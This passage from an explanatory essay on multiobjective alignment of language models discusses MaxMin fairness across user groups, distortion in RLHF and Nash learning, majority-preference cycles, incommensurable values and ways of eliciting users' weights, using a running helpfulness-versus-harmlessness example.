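$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Without a KL penalty, the MaxMin rule mixes A and C equally in the divided population and gives each group 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues call their bound an impossibility result, but no single policy can be ideal for groups that want opposite things, so the MaxMin rule can only divide the loss between them.

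The rule does not account for the size of the groups. When 90% of users want full answers, it lowers the average utility from 0.9 to 0.5 to protect the other 10%. A developer who adopts the rule makes a moral judgment on behalf of all users that this tradeoff is fair.

Comparing groups also raises a technical problem. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices determines only differences between scores, so we can add 5 to all of one group's scores without changing any prediction. That group might then stop being the worst off. Comparing each group's shortfall from its own best policy would remove the arbitrary constant, but not the arbitrary scale. The result would be a Tchebycheff rule with groups in place of objectives. As with constraints, the solution also maximizes some weighted sum over the groups, with weights that the algorithm finds.

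### What comparisons hide

A developer might accept Harsanyi's theorem and aim for the highest average utility, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that ordinary training can miss that target too. The paper measures this failure by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the trained policy's average utility. At a distortion of 2, users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

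Pairwise comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.4 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 40% get 0 from X and 1 from Y. Y has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.24. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, multiplied by a number $\kappa$ that sets how consistently they pick the option they prefer. With $\kappa$ at 5, X wins 53% of comparisons, so a reward model gives X the higher score, and the trained policy achieves 60% of the best average utility. If each user supplies one comparison, no method could detect the problem from this data, because X would also win 53% of the time if every user got 0.025 more utility from X than from Y.

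Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in general but much worse for some methods than others. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use a reward model, optimizes for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any other policy. The table shows how distortion grows with $\kappa$.

| Method | No limit on departure from the starting model | KL limit |
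|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\kappa$, at most on the order of $\kappa^2$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |

Under a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs that users compare. For methods that use one comparison per user, the lowest possible worst-case distortion is roughly $\kappa/2$. At $\kappa = 5$, even the best method can end up with only about 40% of the achievable average utility in the worst case. Distortion may be much lower in real populations.

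Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward model as belonging to a "mythical user" whose choices best explain everybody's data. Training a separate reward model for each objective doesn't avoid this problem. If people disagree about what counts as harmful, the harmlessness score averages over their views before anyone sets a weight or chooses a preference direction.

### When majorities go in circles

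A Condorcet paradox requires majority preferences that form a cycle among at least three options, so an outvoted minority is not enough to create one. Three users can produce such a cycle in the running example. The first user weights helpfulness and harmlessness at (0.7, 0.3). The second values a response at the lower of its two scores and breaks ties in favor of harmlessness. The third uses weights of (0.45, 0.55).

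| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Balance | B | C | A |
| Slightly more harmlessness | C | A | B |

Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A fixed score $r$ that matched these majorities would need

$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$$

which is impossible. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these users' choices gives all three responses the same score, since each wins and loses equally often. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the general result, that a reward model can reproduce a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

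This example depends on the second user, because majorities can't cycle when an odd number of users all rank responses by a weighted sum of the same two scores. For any two responses, the users who prefer the first all have helpfulness weights on the same side of some threshold, so the majority always agrees with the user with the median weight. With three objectives, weights alone can produce a cycle. For example, majorities cycle when three users who each care only about a different objective rank responses scoring (1, 0, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1).

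Nash learning handles a cycle by randomizing, and in the example it would return each response a third of the time. A weighted sum of utilities gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking must go against the majority on at least one pair. How often real users' preferences form cycles is a separate question. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on four datasets of 216 to 363 cycles, but it built these datasets from UltraFeedback ratings by switching the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The datasets show that ratings on several objectives can generate cycles, but they don't show that people's overall judgments do.

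### Choices in which neither option is better

Weights and rays both turn every response into a number, so any two responses are either ranked or exactly tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that hard choices don't fit this scheme. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. Two options that realize such values may be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation Chang calls being "on a par."

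A standard argument for this uses a small improvement. Suppose a user can't say whether the full answer (A) or the refusal (C) is better for some question. If the two were equally good, any improvement to C would make it better than A. Yet the user may still be unable to choose after we raise C from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1), so A and C weren't equal. A weighted sum can't represent this pattern. At equal weights, A and C tie at 0.5, but the improved refusal scores 0.525 and is ranked above A. The ray for an equal preference gives the same ranking, because the improved refusal is slightly closer to it than A is.

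*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies this criticism to reward functions in general, with the example of a person choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences do leave some options unranked, and concludes that a utility function can at best approximate those preferences. Even when people do make a trade-off, a utility function doesn't represent their reasons for it.

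Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options separately by each value, such as honesty or helpfulness. Next, the person commensurates the values, which means working out how they compare in context, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides. Multiobjective alignment already resembles this model. The reward models evaluate the options by each value, and the weight vector or ray commensurates the values, but it always ranks every option.

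The paper therefore recommends vector-valued rewards as a partial remedy, along with utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. A developer could combine the two ideas by using a range of weights. Suppose a user is confident only that helpfulness deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. The model ranks one response above another only if it scores higher under every weight in that range. The model then ranks neither A nor C above the other, even after the small improvement to C.

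One reply is that the apparent gaps in people's preferences may reflect uncertainty about which option is better, or vagueness in the word "better", as the philosopher John Broome has suggested. Another is that incomplete preferences can lead a person into a bad series of trades. Someone might swap A for C, since neither is better, and then swap C for a slightly worse version of A. They can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they gave up earlier. A more practical reply is that a model has to write something, so it needs a rule for the final decision anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact.

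The practical reply is convincing when a choice has to be made, but it doesn't justify discarding the gap before then. A model that keeps the reward vector and a range of weights can detect a hard choice and offer the user both answers, whereas a model trained on a single weighted score can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one that one answer wins narrowly.

Collecting the right data would be difficult. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that a person's choices look the same whether the options are equal, incommensurable or merely uncertain. Annotators could have an "incommensurable" button, but they would need to tell these cases apart themselves.

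### Stating a preference or choosing from examples

Both encodings also assume that users can supply the numbers. Liu and colleagues assert that users struggle to do this, and Agnihotri and colleagues assert that users seldom think in explicit weights, but neither paper tests its claim on people. Older research on decision-making gives some support for the concern. In 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjust their stated weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. For example, price should matter less when two products differ by $10 than when they differ by $1,000, but people don't lower their weight for price nearly enough. Users never see the ranges of reward scores, so they seem likely to make the same error.

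Target balances are hardly easier to state. To use a ray, a person has to say how far a response should fall below the best helpfulness score for each point it falls below the best harmlessness score, and few people know what either best score looks like.

Choosing between finished responses is much easier for the user, and it can reveal weights indirectly. In the running example, someone who picks A over C must have a helpfulness weight above 0.5, if they use weights at all. If someone picks B over both A and C, no weight vector fits their choices. A developer could therefore use a few such choices to test whether weights describe a user before relying on them.

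A developer can also offer several policies and let users pick. PALM's portfolios only need to contain a good policy for every weight vector, so they can leave out balanced options. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) instead maximizes the volume of reward space that a set of solutions dominates together, and users don't have to state a preference beforehand.

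On the straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with area measured from (0, 0), the best single policy by this standard is (0.5, 0.5), which covers 0.25. The best pair is (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), which together cover 0.33, and the best three are at helpfulness 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best policies are spread out because two policies close together cover mostly the same area. If only A, B and C are available, B covers the most area, so a menu of one would contain B, the response that weights never select.

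However, the menu depends on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), A and C each cover an area of 2 and B covers 1.96, so B is no longer on the menu. Changing the units of a reward doesn't affect the menu as long as the reference point is converted to the new units, because the change multiplies every area by the same factor.

A menu of policies suits conflicts that users can settle for themselves, such as how long or how cautious an answer should be, but not conflicts in which one user's choice harms somebody else. A person who picks the full answer to a dangerous question is also choosing for other people, so the developer has to decide which policies to leave off the menu.
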